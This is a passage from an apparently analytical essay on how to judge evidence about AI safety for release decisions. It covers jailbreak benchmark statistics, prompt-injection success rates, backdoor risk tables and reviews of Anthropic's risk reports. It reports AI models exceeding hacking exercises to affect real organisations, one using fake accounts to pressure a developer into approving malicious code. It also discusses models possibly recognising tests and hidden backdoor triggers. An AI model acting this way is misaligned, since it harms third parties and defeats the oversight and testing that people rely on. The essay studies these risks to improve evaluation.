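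The benchmark grades a model by dividing the model's rate of unsafe answers by that of a fixed reference model. A ratio of 0.5 or less means "Very Good" and a ratio of 3 or more means "Poor". If the reference model gave unsafe answers to 10% of requests, a model that did so for 5% would still be "Very Good". Only the top grade, "Excellent", has an absolute limit, an unsafe rate of at most 0.1%. The 264 plain requests are too few to show that a model meets this limit, because even with no unsafe answers, the 95% upper bound on its unsafe rate would be 1.1%.

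All these scores are averages, and the overall gap pools models with very different results. The gap averaged about 21 points for the three smaller models, which implies an average of about zero for the five larger ones. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to plain requests. Someone trying to misuse one of those models could ask plainly, so the higher of the two rates is the relevant one. Success also varied by type of attack, with role-play and template jailbreaks succeeding 35.7% of the time on average, and encoding tricks and several other types 12% to 15%. An attacker who knows this can choose role-play or template jailbreaks, which succeed at nearly twice the overall rate of 18.65%.

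Results by hazard are more useful for a release decision because they partly separate harms by severity. Unsafe answers about violent crimes rose from 1.56% to 16.67%, the largest increase of any category. The starting figure is very uncertain, however, because it represents only three of 192 plain answers (24 requests to each of eight models).

The judge's errors are a bigger problem. On human-labeled answers, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. If it made the same errors in the benchmark, a model that never gave an unsafe answer would still score about 38%, twice the overall rate under attack. The judge must therefore raise far fewer false alarms on typical benchmark answers, perhaps because many are plain refusals. This means readers can't use the published error rates to correct the scores. Maple, Yucel and colleagues warn against treating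 the absolute rates as precise. They consider the judge stable enough for relative grades, since errors that affect all models equally partly cancel, but acknowledge that some errors may differ between models.

The benchmark gives a reasonable comparison of how well models resist known, single-message jailbreaks. It tests neither adaptive attacks nor data poisoning, so a good grade is almost no evidence about whether a model has a planted backdoor.

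### What developers report

Developers sometimes publish attack-success rates for more than one number of attempts, which lets readers choose the rate that fits the attacker they expect. Anthropic reported that 17.8% of prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. A company whose agent reads email from strangers all day should plan for the 200-attempt rate.

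A rate also depends on what the developer counts as an opportunity to fail. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organizations' real systems during hacking exercises. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. The fourth was in a set of transcripts the search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar or greater severity.

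Four cases in 481 million transcripts is one in 120 million. But only 9.2 million of those transcripts showed possible signs of internet access, and four in 9.2 million is one in 2.3 million. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test with a far higher rate. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. In nine of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% interval of 10% to 36%), the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations.

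Someone deciding whether to give a hacking agent internet access should pay most attention to the 21%, because that test comes closest to the intended use. But the test covered only one model and one exercise, with the usual cyber safeguards switched off. The average also gives all nine runs equal weight, regardless of how serious each was. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one incident in which the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code.

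Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The improvement should carry over to real use at least in part if it came from better training, but it may not carry over at all if the newer models recognized the test. Both explanations fit the lower rate, so people deciding on a release need other evidence to tell them apart.

### Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

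For the most severe harms, Anthropic bases its case on a long argument instead of a success rate. The headline claims in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) distinguish two kinds of severe misalignment that Anthropic's tests might have missed. Anthropic claims that the pervasive kind is very unlikely to exist. For the context-dependent kind, which is a form of hidden behavior, it claims only that expected harm is low. It also lists as a limitation that some context-dependent forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

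The argument separates threats that people could reverse from those they could not, which an attack success rate doesn't do. But its conclusions are mostly in words, such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely", rather than numbers. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the document, notes that Anthropic's rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low". Without numerical limits for those words, an outsider can't tell how large the increase was.

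In October, the evaluation group METR examined this part of the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because safeguards or alignment training had made them safe. They judged that Anthropic's report fell well short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was relatively lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

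An assessment that finds a low risk is only weak evidence if it might have missed a higher one, as with a search that finds no failures. METR (2026) had already made a similar point in March about an earlier Anthropic report. It mainly disagreed with the report about how sensitive the alignment tests were, since they may be less sensitive if models know when they are being tested.

Limited capability is a legitimate reason to release a model, because a model that can't cause a catastrophe won't cause one whatever its triggers are. But this reason weakens as models become more capable. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. A low risk rating can also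 lack adequate support, as METR (2026) found in May of the "very low" rating for the same kind of risk in Anthropic's February report.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI companies' safety claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to publish far more of the underlying evidence so readers can form their own views. This would also help with hidden behaviors, since readers who have the results for each trigger don't need to accept the developer's choice of score.

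### Aviation and nuclear power

Older industries also must make decisions about failures too rare to measure. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) cites US Federal Aviation Administration guidance that the probability of a catastrophic failure should be below one in a billion per flight-hour. At that rate, a fleet flying 50 million hours a year would average one such failure every 20 years. Nuclear regulators require several layers of protection, continuing checks of the assumptions behind the safety case, and an explicit analysis of uncertainty instead of a single estimate.

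Butler and Finelli showed that nobody could test a whole aircraft for long enough to confirm a rate of one failure in a billion hours. Redundancy makes very low rates easier to support. If two safeguards fail independently, each on one attack in 1,000, both fail on one in a million. About 3,000 tests of each safeguard without a failure would support this, compared with three million tests of the whole system. But the calculation depends heavily on independence. If a tenth of the attacks that defeat the first safeguard also defeat the second, both fail on one attack in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often. Alotaibi and Ahmed's six combined safeguards failed more often under direct attack than the separate tests had suggested.

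A safeguard also has to be running to stop attacks. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a gap in the company's chemical and biological classifiers that Anthropic failed to notice for eleven months. Suppose a filter lets through 5% of attacks when it works but is off one day in ten. On average, 14.5% of attacks get through, nearly three times the rate in the test. An attacker who notices when the filter is off will succeed even more often.

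Engineers in these industries combine such figures through probabilistic risk assessment. For a nuclear plant, they trace the sequences of events that could damage the reactor core and estimate how likely each sequence is. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why the usual method of combining component failure rates doesn't transfer to AI. Unlike a power grid, which consists of generators and transformers with known failure rates, a neural network does not divide into such parts. An AI system can also find new ways to fail, and further training can change how it makes decisions.

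Their version therefore uses coarse bands, such as factors of ten, for likelihood and severity. Assessors describe how a feature of the system could lead to harm, estimate each step, and record their evidence and assumptions. A report card then combines the estimates. For a planted backdoor, the steps might look like this:

| Step | Assumed range |
|---|---|
| Someone planted a backdoor | 0.1% to 1% |
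| It survived the defense | 1% to 10% |
| The attacker uses it within a year | 10% to 100% |
| All three | One in a million to one in a thousand |

The range for each step covers a factor of ten, so the range for all three covers a factor of a thousand. Publishing only the middle value would hide this uncertainty. The table also shows where better evidence would help. Showing that every source of training data was trustworthy might lower the first range more than any further test of the defense could lower the second. The ranges are judgments, and experts may all be wrong in the same direction, but readers can dispute a written assumption more easily than an overall rating of "low".

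Navaie uses the aviation figure as an analogy, not a target for AI, where failure modes are poorly defined and change over time. Navaie proposes a code of eight principles for AI safety research, including independent verification and attention to worst cases. In a pilot review of ten alignment papers, Navaie found worst-case or adversarial results in four and independent verification of the main claim in none. With ten papers and one reader, the true share with independent verification could be as high as 28%, but even that would be low for evidence about catastrophic risks.

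### Would a strict standard block every release?

Probably no useful language model would pass a standard that required every attack to fail. Nasr and colleagues broke most of the defenses they tested, and a model with random outputs may eventually fail on almost any request. A rule requiring proof that no secret trigger exists would be just as impossible to meet. Blocking a release also deprives people of whatever benefits the model would have brought, and a less careful company may release a similar one.

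Mowshowitz (2026) recounts a related dispute in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Nathan Calvin criticized Anthropic for dropping its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

Navaie proposes requiring stricter evidence as the possible harm becomes more severe and harder to reverse. The assistant that adds useless lines could go on sale after a few hundred tests, while an agent that controls a power station would need much more evidence. A standard can also specify the attack family and the budget, which makes it possible to pass. It can apply to the whole system, as in nuclear safety, which doesn't depend on a valve that never fails. A developer could likewise release a model with a known 5% failure rate if other safeguards reliably stopped the resulting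 harm.

These replies answer the objection for most products, but not fully for an agent that could do irreversible harm and might have a secret trigger. The test results provide little evidence about such a trigger, so someone would have to show that the other safeguards work without the model's cooperation. If nobody can show that, refusing the release seems to be the right result of the standard. The developer may still be able to release a version with fewer powers.

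A release decision also can't be final, because a behavior triggered by a date may not appear until later, and customers may retrain the model or connect it to new tools. METR (2026) argued in June that assessing a company at regular intervals is more promising than assessing each model once at release.

### What a report on a defense should contain

To judge the residual risk for their own use, readers would need the following:

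- The behavior that counts as a failure, in any wording, and the judge's error rates on human-labeled outputs from the same test.
- How the testers chose or generated the triggers, and whether the defense's developers knew them in advance.
- The number of failures and tries for every combination of trigger and prompt, before and after the defense, so that readers can compute their own score.
- The attacker's knowledge, access and budget, with success rates for one try and for the full budget.
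- The best single attack and the union coverage, including adaptive attacks, with a retest of the worst attacks on new prompts.
- Upper confidence bounds for the tested triggers and, separately, for other triggers from the same source, with the number of independent cases behind each.
- The assumed exposure to each trigger, as a range, and how the result changes across that range.
- The harm from each type of failure, whether anyone could undo it, and whether many users would suffer it at once.
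- The model's performance on ordinary prompts, and the same measurements for a matching model that nobody poisoned, both before and after brief retraining.
- How often the search or internal tool finds planted behaviors, separately for each behavior and planting method, and how often it raises false alarms on clean models.
- Any evidence that the model can tell tests from real use.
- Which other safeguards the system relies on, how often they are running, and how often the same attack defeats several of them.
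- The exact model version and settings, who checked the results independently, and which changes would make a new test necessary.
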